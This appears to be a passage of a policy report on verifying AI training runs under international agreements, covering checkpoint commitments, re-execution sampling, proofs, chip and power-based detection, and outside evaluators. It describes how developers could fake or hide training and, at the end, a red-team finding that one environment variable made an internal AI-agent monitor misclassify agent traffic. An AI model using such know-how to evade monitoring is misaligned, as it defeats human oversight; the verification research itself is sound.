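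Inspectors shouldn't accept a checkpoint as genuine just because training resumes smoothly from it. *LLMTailor* (2026) describes a tool that assembles a new checkpoint from layers of several older ones. According to its instructions, training should resume at the step where it failed, with almost the same loss as in an uninterrupted run. The tool is meant to save storage, but it shows that a run can restart convincingly from a state it was never in. Inspectors therefore have to compare the weights as well as the loss.

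### From a saved file to a repeated segment

Suppose the developer in the example saves a checkpoint every hour. This divides the 145 days into 3,480 segments of about 180 training steps each.

After saving each checkpoint, the developer makes a commitment to it by running the file through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string.

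The developer would normally arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. To do this, the developer splits the checkpoint into pieces, hashes each piece, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash, the root, is left. If inspectors later ask for a piece, the developer provides it with one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. The inspectors use these to recompute the path up to the root and confirm that the piece belongs to the checkpoint, without seeing the rest. For a 28-terabyte checkpoint split into one-megabyte pieces, each piece requested needs 25 neighbouring hashes, or 800 bytes.

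Next, the developer registers the root by sending it to the inspectors or publishing it in a record that neither side can alter. Designs differ on when this happens. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer registers a root after each full pass through its data. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), it registers the record of the whole run once, at the end. Hourly registration would suit inspectors better. A root registered on day 29 commits the developer to the model's state on that day, whereas a developer that registered nothing until day 145 would have nearly four months to rewrite day 29's record.

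Frequent registration also helps with a weakness Berghoff found in his own scheme. A cheat could pack many extra training steps on forbidden data into one segment and report the usual number. If a root is due every hour, the extra steps have to fit into that hour, which takes extra chips.

The inspectors draw segments at random only after the commitment. If the developer knew the choice in advance, it could run those segments honestly and fake the others. SciCheck and OVIG can take their random numbers from a public source that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the next block in a blockchain, so that neither side can influence the draw.

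Nguyen and colleagues point out that if inspectors reveal their choices gradually, a developer who knows the total number will know after the last one that the remaining segments won't be inspected, as in von Stengel's game with a fixed number of inspections. They suggest deciding separately whether to inspect each segment, with the same small probability every time.

The inspectors then re-execute each segment they have drawn. They load the starting checkpoint, confirm that it matches the registered root, and run the 180 or so steps with the recorded data and settings. SciCheck measures how far their result is from the registered one:

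error = distance from repeated end to registered end ÷ distance from repeated end to start

A segment trained as declared gives an error close to zero. If the developer skipped the training and registered the same weights at both ends, the error is exactly 1. The inspectors accept any error below an agreed tolerance.

The segments must also connect. In OVIG, each segment begins from the state that ended the previous one, the first state must match the declared starting model, and the last must match the model the trainer delivers. SciCheck as published lacks this requirement, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer could register segments from one run and submit the model from another. Comparing the registered hashes would prevent this.

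### How many segments to check

Suppose a share f of the segments is false. A random draw misses the false ones with probability 1 − f, and n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching the developer is therefore

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the segments are false, 59 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of draws needed hardly depends on the length of the run, just as a pollster needs about the same sample for a large country as for a small one. In the example, 59 hourly segments are about 1.7% of the run's compute.

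SciCheck's experiments roughly match the formula. Nguyen and colleagues had a dishonest trainer stop early and fake the rest of the record, and they checked 10 segments. When 10% of the run was fake, the formula predicted that up to 35% of runs would pass, and 31% to 49% did, depending on the type of network. When 30% was fake, it predicted 3%, and 2% to 4% passed. When half was fake, none passed.

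Repeating even a small share of a very large run takes a lot of computing. The 59 segments take about 8.5×10^24 operations, not far below one of the legal thresholds, 10^25. Repeating them would occupy all 100,000 chips for 59 hours, or 10,000 similar chips for about 25 days. Shorter segments take less computing to repeat but require more checkpoints.

| Time between checkpoints | Segments in the run | Storage if all are kept | Share of the run to repeat for a 95% chance |
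|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 145 | 4 petabytes | about 34% |
| One hour | 3,480 | 97 petabytes | 1.7% |
| Ten minutes | 20,880 | 585 petabytes | 0.3% |

(With only 145 segments, the draws use up a large part of the run, so about 50 are enough.)

The developer doesn't have to keep every checkpoint until the end. In SciCheck, the trainer registers a batch of checkpoints, learns which segments the verifier has drawn, keeps those and deletes the rest. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in the experiments. In the example, inspectors could draw once a day. The developer would then hold one day's hourly checkpoints, about 0.7 petabytes, plus at most 3.3 petabytes for the 59 segments. The total is about as much as keeping one checkpoint a day. But inspectors who become suspicious later can't go back to a deleted hour, so the checkpoints at critical stages are worth keeping even if their segments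 aren't drawn.

Sampling works well against long violations. If the developer lied about what it did for ten days in the middle of the run, nearly 7% of the segments would be false, and 59 draws would expose the lie more than 98% of the time.

Random checks are poor at catching short falsifications. Berghoff describes a run with 2,500 segments, of which the attacker falsifies 5 and the verifier checks 50. The attacker escapes detection about 90% of the time. In this report's example, 59 random checks would have only a 1.7% chance of finding a single false hour.

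A short violation can still matter. Su and colleagues tampered with 100 of 10,000 steps to change a model's answer to one chosen input. They succeeded for all ten inputs they tried on each of two models, while the main measure of accuracy moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If 1% of the segments in the example were false, 59 draws would catch this about 45% of the time, and inspectors would need 299 draws, nearly 9% of the run, to reach 95%. Random re-execution is therefore a good way to check how much compute a run used or what data it mostly trained on, but it could easily miss a hidden behaviour that somebody planted in an hour.

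### Why identical code gives different numbers

The same code usually doesn't produce exactly the same weights each time, because chips round the result of each calculation and differences in the order of the calculations can therefore change the weights. This makes it harder to compare a repeated segment with the original.

Chips round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. If a chip kept only three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but training involves sums with thousands of terms. Different chip models split these sums up differently, and even a single chip may finish the parts in a different order when it repeats a sum. Inspectors who repeat a segment on 10,000 chips instead of 100,000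 also change the order.

Software can force a fixed order. ByteDance's engineers sometimes compare loss curves bit for bit after a restart, so exact repetition is possible on a large cluster. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that exact repetition slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight chips. The slowdown can be much larger with tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each layer of a large model across several chips. The paper also reports that the available settings for exact repetition then reduce the speed of communication between the chips by 64% to 89%.

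The alternative is to allow some difference between the original and repeated results, but a trainer can use that allowance to hide faked steps. SciCheck's tolerance for one type of image-recognition network ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 because the calculations did not repeat exactly. In one test, the trainer faked the last 15 of a segment's 50 steps, and the segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

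Faulty chips that return wrong numbers, like those at Meta, would also produce a segment that doesn't repeat. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya writes that false alarms will soon wreck an agreement between rival states if inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation. But checks won't deter a state from cheating if it can blame every mismatch on a malfunction. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a procedure for attributing each mismatch to either error or malice.

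Inspections would quite often require a procedure for handling failed checks, even when the developer is honest. If honest segments failed 0.4% of the time, an honest developer would have about a 21% chance of at least one failure in 59 checks. A sensible first response to a failure would be to repeat the segment on other chips.

### From an early proposal to working tests

Berghoff's 2020 scheme already had most of the protocol: checkpoints in a hash tree, a signed root, and a random choice of segments to repeat. He did not test it on real training, and he assumed that repeating a segment would give exactly the same result. He was also thinking of much smaller networks, with up to about 130 million weights, whose complete checkpoints take at most 2 gigabytes. The checkpoints in the example are 14,000 times larger.

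*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) showed in experiments that such a check can work despite small differences between chips. The trainer trains as usual but logs its checkpoints and the batches of data used between them, and a verifier repeats whichever steps it chooses. Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check work done by hired computers. They argued that forging a log by working backwards from the finished model would take at least as much computing as honest training.

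Their assumptions suit an ownership dispute better than an inspection. The forger they had in mind knows the model and its training data but not the random choices made in the original run, whereas an AI developer under inspection knows those choices because it made them.

Other researchers later showed that a dishonest trainer could produce logs that passed the check with less computation than honest training takes, as Nguyen and colleagues recount. Newer designs therefore give the trainer less freedom. OVIG fixes the data order, random seeds and settings before training starts, and the trainer must commit to its record before anyone selects the segments to check.

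Su and colleagues also changed what the verifier compares. Proof-of-Learning reduces the difference between two sets of weights to a single distance, which can hide a large change to a few weights. OVIG compares gradients, the corrections that the training step calculates for each weight. Before the run, somebody repeats short honest segments on various chips and records how much the gradients differ, from the smallest differences to the largest. The verifier rejects a segment if its differences are more than three times as large as the honest ones at any point in that range.

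Su and colleagues tested this on ten types of chip from Nvidia and AMD, with four models for language, image recognition and image generation. OVIG rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps, even before they tripled the limit. When they reused a limit on a different dataset, chip or part of the model, it rejected at most 1.1%. OVIG caught every shortcut they tested, including a trainer that skipped a tenth of each batch and one that secretly used less precise arithmetic.

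Su and colleagues also compared the two methods against an attacker who knows the rules and tampers as much as the check allows. On Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, none of these attacks succeeded against the single-distance method when the verifier checked every step. With segments of 200 steps, about an hour in the example, 19% succeeded, and with segments of 2,000 steps they all did. None succeeded against OVIG. Su and colleagues were testing their own method, so an independent repeat would be welcome.

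OVIG added 14.3% to the cost of training when five verifiers each checked 5% of the run. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage from about 91 terabytes to 46 gigabytes. But the verifiers in that setting draw only 25 of 500 segments, so they would have about a 72% chance of catching a trainer that faked 5% of them. Su and colleagues compensate with a deposit of about $490 that a cheating trainer would lose. Under Avenhaus's condition, such a deposit can deter cheating on a small commercial job but would hardly deter a state.

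The tests were also much smaller than the run in the example, where the developer trains all 2 trillion weights. In most of the tests on Qwen3-4B, Su and colleagues trained only about 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights, a common way to save compute when adapting an existing model. They also checked that honest segments still passed when they trained about 1 billion.

In SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues used even smaller networks, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, to test whether a verifier could skip re-execution and instead look for suspicious patterns in the statistics that a trainer reports at every step, such as the loss and the size of the gradient. These statistics helped expose some kinds of tampering, but they did not reliably expose a trainer that stopped early and filled in the rest of the record with slightly altered copies of its earlier statistics. In that case, the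 detectors rated a fake run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Inspectors who only review loss curves and logs could miss the same kind of fraud.

The complete SciCheck method rejected no honest runs for two of its three types of network and 4.4% of them for the third. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the model again, mostly because the verifier first trains its own model for comparison. This would be infeasible for a run of 5×10^26 operations. But repeating the chosen segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, and inspectors could calibrate their tolerance on short stretches of training, as OVIG does.

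Neither paper tests reinforcement learning, the stage for which inspectors may most want a reliable record. The model's answers at that stage depend on random choices and sometimes on outside software that won't respond the same way twice. A developer could commit to the answers and their scores as they are produced, and inspectors could then repeat the step that adjusts the weights. Inspectors would still need another way to check that the answers and scores were genuine.

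### Proofs that keep the model secret

Whoever re-executes a segment needs the weights, the code and some of the data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. Su and colleagues say that OVIG does not keep data private during an audit. Cankaya proposes re-executing the segment inside the developer's guarded facility, in a sealed system that gives the inspectors only an answer in an agreed form.

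A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could in principle make even that unnecessary. The developer translates a calculation into a very large set of equations, with the secret weights as hidden values. Software then produces a short proof that the equations hold for the weights the developer committed to. Inspectors can check the proof quickly, without repeating the calculation. For training, the proof would have to cover every prediction, gradient and adjustment of the weights.

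Producing such proofs is extremely slow. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than ordinary use of a model because it is long, often random, and depends at each step on what came before. It covers Kaizen, a system that combines proofs across many steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the example's 630,000 steps one after another would take about 18 years, even if its model were as small as VGG-11.

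*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the natural place to start, because a developer can leave a large model fixed and train only a small add-on. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report about 250 seconds for one such step on a model with 13 billion parameters. For full training, they cite an estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proofs would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. On that estimate, the example's 100,000 chips would need about 200,000 years to produce the proofs.

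Existing proofs also check a slightly different calculation from the one the chips did, because the proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic while the chips round their results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this difference for checking a model's answer, but not for showing that particular chips carried out a particular sequence of operations.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to avoid most of this work. During the run, the developer would commit to intermediate results from every layer at every step. Inspectors would later choose a step and some random entries in its results, and the developer would prove only that those entries were correct, including the rounding. By the same sampling formula, if at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that 4,605 draws miss them all is at most about 10^−20. The proofs could also include a running count of operations,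 so that the developer could not produce them once the count passed a declared limit.

They estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, around the middle of 2029. Nobody has built such a system, and the paper lists thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the calculation of gradients for a model with even a million parameters. They say nobody has demonstrated this, although they also credit earlier systems with doing it for larger models in simplified arithmetic. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters on each token.

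Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving something less ambitious. In zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what loss the checkpoint achieves on it. Because the auditor chooses the text after the commitment, the developer can't tune the model to it. The main operations take 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion parameters, and the auditor can check the proof in under half a second. The auditor learns nothing about the weights beyond the loss.

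This would let inspectors measure a witnessed checkpoint without receiving a copy of it. The result would show how well the checkpoint predicts certain text, or how it scores on a simple test of whether it refuses harmful requests, but would not show how the developer trained it.

### Which step still needs a witness

A commitment proves that a particular file existed by the time somebody registered it. If the re-executed segments match, inspectors can also be fairly confident that somebody carried out most of the declared computation, but they still don't know where or when.

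Suppose the developer trained a model last year and kept the complete transcript. It could declare the same run again and register one old checkpoint every hour while using its 100,000 chips for something forbidden. Every root would arrive on time, and every segment would reproduce correctly when rerun.

Inspectors can contribute random inputs to make it harder for the developer to compute checkpoints in advance. In the scheme by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor picks random items from the committed dataset once the developer has registered its plan, and the developer must perform and prove a complete training step on them. This prevents only the first step from being computed in advance. Inspectors could also supply a new random number each day to set the order of the data, so that nobody could have computed that day's checkpoints earlier. But the developer could still run the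 declared training on chips that the inspectors don't know about, leaving the declared chips free for other work.

An independent witness has to check that the developer's record matches what the chips did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that otherwise every commitment comes from the developer, which could invent a consistent record for work its machines never did. They propose that auditors attach devices to the network cables to hash the traffic between machines during the run, so that inspectors can compare the hashes with the developer's record. Cankaya proposes similar devices, with continuous monitoring of their cabling and of everyone who enters the data centre, because a developer could otherwise rewire or replace the devices.

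A cloud company could be the witness when the developer rents its chips. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a small proof-of-concept training service that itself hashes and signs the data, settings and finished model, so nobody has to trust the customer's account of the run. The service accepts only a few approved kinds of training job and doesn't let customers run their own code, a restriction no frontier developer would accept. Under this approach, a developer that owns its data centre would also be acting as its own witness.

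Even a perfectly witnessed record can't rule out a forked run on other chips. Inspectors would have to look for one separately, for instance with snapshots taken by the chips themselves. A faithful record also doesn't show that the model is safe. Similarly, Berghoff notes that his method shows which data went into a model, but someone still has to check whether the data are harmful.

Inspectors need to be on site before the run starts, to install the network devices and check the wiring, and stage notice of the start would give them time to do so. They don't need to be there when the developer saves a checkpoint, because the developer can register the root over the internet at any hour. If re-execution takes place on the developer's own machines, inspectors should be there to make sure that those machines run the registered code on the registered files. They choose the date of that visit,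 which can be weeks after the segment they want to repeat.

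## How could inspectors detect a run that was never declared?

A developer that gives stage notice has to keep checkpoints, receive visitors and answer questions, all of which it could avoid by saying nothing. If inspectors can't find a run that nobody announced, only developers who would obey anyway will give notice, and they will be at a disadvantage against those who don't. Under Avenhaus's condition for deterrence, no realistic penalty for staying silent is large enough when the chance of detection is close to zero. The nuclear test treaty could rely on seismometers to expose a large unannounced explosion, but a training run produces no comparable signal.

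A developer could hide a run on chips that inspectors know about, by using them for more than the declared work, or on chips that inspectors don't know exist. In either case inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing, but they have to find the unknown chips first.

### Fingerprints from inside the chips

Shavit's 2023 design would make chips keep evidence of what they have trained. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a portion of the weights and updates it at every training step. About once every ten days, at a random moment, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) would pause the work, copy that portion to the developer's storage and compute a hash of it. The chip would keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing must be random because a developer that knew the schedule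 could load harmless weights just before each copy.

Inspectors would then pick chips at random from a directory that lists each chip's owner. They could visit the data centre, or the developer could send the chips to a neutral site after removing any sensitive storage. The inspectors would check each serial number against the directory, in case the developer had sold or swapped the chip, then read the hashes and look for tampering. Shavit assumes that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, but rarely without leaving physical damage.

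For every hash of a chip's weights, the developer would have to supply the transcript of the training run that produced them, and inspectors would re-execute parts of the transcript to check that it was genuine. If the developer couldn't supply one, the chip had probably worked on an undeclared run. A developer might also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can regenerate.

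A very large run leaves hashes on so many chips that inspectors can catch it without checking many of them. The table gives Shavit's estimates of how many chips inspectors would have to check each year.

| Limit on the size of a run | Developer owns 100,000 chips | Developer owns 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10^23 operations (GPT-3, a model from 2020) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 10^25 operations | 771 | 77,200 |
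| 1.3×10^26 operations | 60 | 6,020 |

These numbers give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, if each chip does 10^15 operations a second. They apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because only weights recorded after a run passes the limit are incriminating. In the bottom row, doing another 1.3×10^26 operations within a year takes about 4,000 of the 100,000 chips. About 95% of those 4,000 record at least one hash in any 30 days. Nearly 4% of the developer's chips therefore carry evidence, and inspecting 60 chips at random would miss all of them about one time in ten. To catch a run before it finishes, inspectors would have to set a lower limit and check more chips.

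Shavit also estimated the staff needed to catch a run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world. With 10 million chips in the world, each three times as fast as those in the table, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Nvidia alone was shipping millions of chips a year by 2023, so the world's stock may well have passed 10 million since the estimate. The number of inspectors needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips, so 20 million chips would need about 460.

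A bigger difficulty is that the same chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for firmware to distinguish that work from training. He would therefore exempt some chips from recording, so inspectors could confirm only that no forbidden run had taken place on the chips they were allowed to monitor.

Parts of the design now exist. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, many chips already have some form of secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and others have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing the data to each other. Britain's AISI has used it in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But the paper expects that attackers could break current versions. Researchers have also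 tested re-execution, though on small runs. The central component is still missing: monitoring firmware whose reports inspectors can trust does not yet exist, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper based on 18 expert interviews, sets out six "layers", each of which could in principle be enough to verify an entire agreement, so verification would not depend on the chips alone.

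| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Partly built, with unsolved technical problems | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Inspectors could add some versions to existing chips, but the devices and analysis need development | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
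| Analogue sensors | Meters measure, for example, power use, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | Inspectors could add them to existing chips, but would probably need trusted computers for the analysis | Small violations could hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready, and relatively simple | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
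| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Ready, and relatively simple | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | In use already, and possible without the other side's consent | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The paper gives no dates for when the unfinished layers might be ready. It says that developers could probably evade the first three until research makes substantial progress, while the other three could offer some assurance with little preparation. It outlines plausible answers to every technical problem it identifies, but nobody has built or stress-tested many of them.

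The six layers are also not fully independent. A state that staffs a secret project only with loyal people weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and makes it harder for foreign agencies to recruit informants.

Whatever layers they use, inspectors have to establish that the declared runs took place as declared, that those runs complied with the rules, that known chips did nothing else, and that there are no hidden chips. A developer that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of these the inspectors check least well, so perfect monitoring of every known data centre would make a secret one more attractive.

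### What a chip's power supply reveals

A chip's own software reports its power use, but the operator controls that software and could replay old readings from permitted work. In 2026, researchers published several tests of analogue sensors as an alternative. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. The probe needs no cooperation from the software. It can distinguish training from inference, when a finished model answers users, because only training adjusts the model's weights, and that step draws less current than the calculations before it.

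Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program trained on such recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work 97% of the time for models absent from its training data. Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. In three of the four cases, an improved program detected at least 99% of the disguised training, even though it was trained without examples of that disguise. For the fourth disguise, it detected between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule aimed at the traces that training leaves raised this to at least 98%. However, an operator might find a disguise that nobody has tried.

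In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) set up a detector using only recordings of a GPU's current during permitted work, which was inference and idling. The detector flags anything that looks different, so inspectors don't have to guess how a developer will disguise its training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200, using a model with only 168 million weights. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

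That false-alarm rate could be higher on a busy chip, because the test chip was active for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. The results are compatible with as many as six false alarms an hour during inference. Even at one every 8.8 hours per chip, probes on all 100,000 chips in the example would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips departing from their declared work at the same time. An alarm also doesn't prove that anybody trained a model, since the detector reacts the same way to any undeclared computing.

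Kimpson found that the detector could fail either by raising false alarms or by missing training without any warning. When the reference recordings left out idling, the detector raised an alarm for nearly all of the idle time, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. But if the operator trained a model while inspectors were making the reference recordings, the detector could treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Test runs of known training exposed one case in which the detector failed without warning, but would have missed another.

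Inspectors therefore have a good reason to be on site when they make the reference recordings. They also need to repeat the recordings, because a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. The timing of these visits would depend on when the developer starts a new kind of work, which could fall well outside the announced stages of a large run.

Installing a probe on every chip would be a large job. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, considered using one meter for a whole facility. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In their simulations, this cycle repeated about once a second. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, their program detected it in at least 96% of the five-minute stretches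 that contained it, and raised false alarms in 1% of the stretches that didn't.

A day has 288 such stretches, so a 1% false alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at every facility. Combining the evidence from a whole day reduced this to roughly one per thousand days. The program still caught 87% of day-long runs that used the most effective of the eight concealment methods Kimpson and colleagues tried. In small training experiments, that method also required 93% more compute to reach the same loss.

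The results come from a model of a data centre's power use, not from measurements at a real one. Large batches of inference might produce a rhythm similar to that of training and set off false alarms. The program also searched for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, far shorter than the 20-second steps on Meta's cluster. It might pick up shorter cycles within such a step, but the simulations don't test this.

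### Subtracting the declared work

In the example, a meter that only recognises training would tell inspectors what they already know, because the developer has declared a training run. They need to know whether the chips are doing any more than that. If they can work out how much energy the declared run should use, they can subtract it from the total:

total energy = energy of declared work + energy of hidden work + overhead

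The overhead is what a chip draws regardless of the work, for instance through leakage of current. The difficulty is that the same number of operations can use very different amounts of energy. When Kimpson and colleagues measured Nvidia A100 chips, an operation in a common 16-bit number format took between 1.1 and 2.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. A developer could do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saved on something else. The meter therefore leaves room for

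hidden operations = uncertain energy ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of a chip's capacity. The inspectors are then uncertain about roughly 143 watts for the declared work and 41 watts for the overhead. At 0.51 picojoules per hidden operation, those 184 watts could power about 3.6×10^14 hidden operations a second, or 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity refers to 16-bit work, and the chip can do simpler arithmetic up to twice as fast. This is a theoretical ceiling, and in an actual attempt Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

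If a declaration is accurate, inspectors can reduce the uncertainty by re-running the declared work on their own chips and measuring its energy use. Each row of the table adds to what inspectors know or assume in the rows above.

| What inspectors know or assume | Hidden work they can't rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy it uses, from re-running it | 34% |
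| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two measured examples of real AI work | 7.1% |
| The chip stays in use, so its overhead is never that of a cold chip | 5.9% |

The improvement in the second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, because clock speed affects the energy per operation. There is no usable way yet to check that speed independently. Without one, re-running the work leaves the figure at about 100%, so inspectors gain very little.

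The figures also come from single chips of one model, and Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that they apply to a whole cluster. Even if they did, a 5.9% margin could hide about 3×10^25 operations during the example run, three times the lower legal threshold. Power meters look more useful for detecting training at a facility that declared only inference than for ruling out a modest second run beside a declared one.

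Advance notice of a run's stages would support this method only if it included enough detail for inspectors to repeat the work. Inspectors can't work out how much energy the chips should use on a given day just from a message that the run will pass 10^26 operations around day 29. They also need the code, the settings and at least samples of the data, all of which they could examine on a secure computer that both sides trust.

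Inspectors could apply the same subtraction to network traffic. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, so a tap might reveal traffic that the declared run doesn't explain. Inspectors would learn more about the work from this traffic than from a power meter. But proving from the traffic that a cluster did only what its operator declared is an unsolved problem, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

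### Chips that nobody has declared

Meters and taps don't help at a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, which efficient training chips need. Inspectors could count the output there and enter each chip's identity number in the directory when it reached its owner. Owners would report sales and losses, and whoever last held a missing chip would have to account for it.

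Such a directory works best for chips made after it begins. When Shavit wrote, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of training chips, and governments might be unable to locate many of them. Small errors also matter in a large directory. If 2% of 10 million chips went untracked, someone who gathered those 200,000 chips in one place could repeat the example run's entire pre-training in about 73 days.

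Satellite images may help inspectors find a large undeclared building with its own power supply and heavy cooling, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats such images only as a supplement to its six layers of verification. Chips spread over many ordinary buildings would be much harder to spot, though training across sites would need fast connections between them.

Whistleblowers can report undeclared runs at hidden sites as well as known ones. If each person who knows about a secret run has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will do so when 50 people know, but only about a 10% chance when five know. A run on tens of thousands of chips needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, which favours the inspectors. Assuming independence overstates the inspectors' chances, however, because people on a secret project may have been chosen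 for their loyalty and may face the same threats.

Even with all these methods, inspectors can't prove that no other run exists, but they can estimate how large a run they might have missed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* limits its claims to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and warns that a developer could combine a small violation at a known site with another at a secret one. It suggests setting the limit for each at half the total that the agreement is meant to catch.

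That limit would also need regular revision as chips and algorithms improve. According to the paper, verification probably cannot stop violations at any fixed level indefinitely. It proposes that inspectors focus on the most advanced models, so that governments can prepare defences before others can build equivalent models with fewer chips.

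## What have outside evaluators been able to observe inside AI companies?

Most methods for checking an unwilling developer are still untested, but a few outside evaluators have worked inside AI companies since March 2026. The companies invited them, and they mainly look for flaws in safeguards. They aren't there to search for hidden runs, but their visits show how much of a training run an outsider can see, how early the outsider hears about it, and how much the public learns.

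### Tests from outside

Outside evaluators usually work remotely, sending a model questions and tasks shortly before its release. In KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, says they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for Astra, but it narrowed its tests and ended up with four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

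Evaluators therefore do hear about a release in advance, though the company decides how far in advance. By then the model is nearly finished, and they see little of how the company made it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that companies can almost dictate the terms because they hold all the bargaining power. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

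In early 2026, METR ran an exercise that wasn't tied to a model release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which could include non-public information only with the company's approval. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. METR could learn about models that no customer had used, but it still relied heavily on what the companies chose to tell it.

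### The first evaluators on site

Evaluators see more when they work in the company's offices and use its systems. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) call this an embedded assessment if the evaluators' access to systems, staff and documents resembles an employee's. They date the first embedded assessment to March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

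METR found that changing a single environment variable made the monitoring system misclassify traffic from internal agents, so it was much less likely to monitor them. An environment variable is a setting that programs read from the computer they run on. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. No test of the finished model would have exposed it, because the flaw was in the software around the model.

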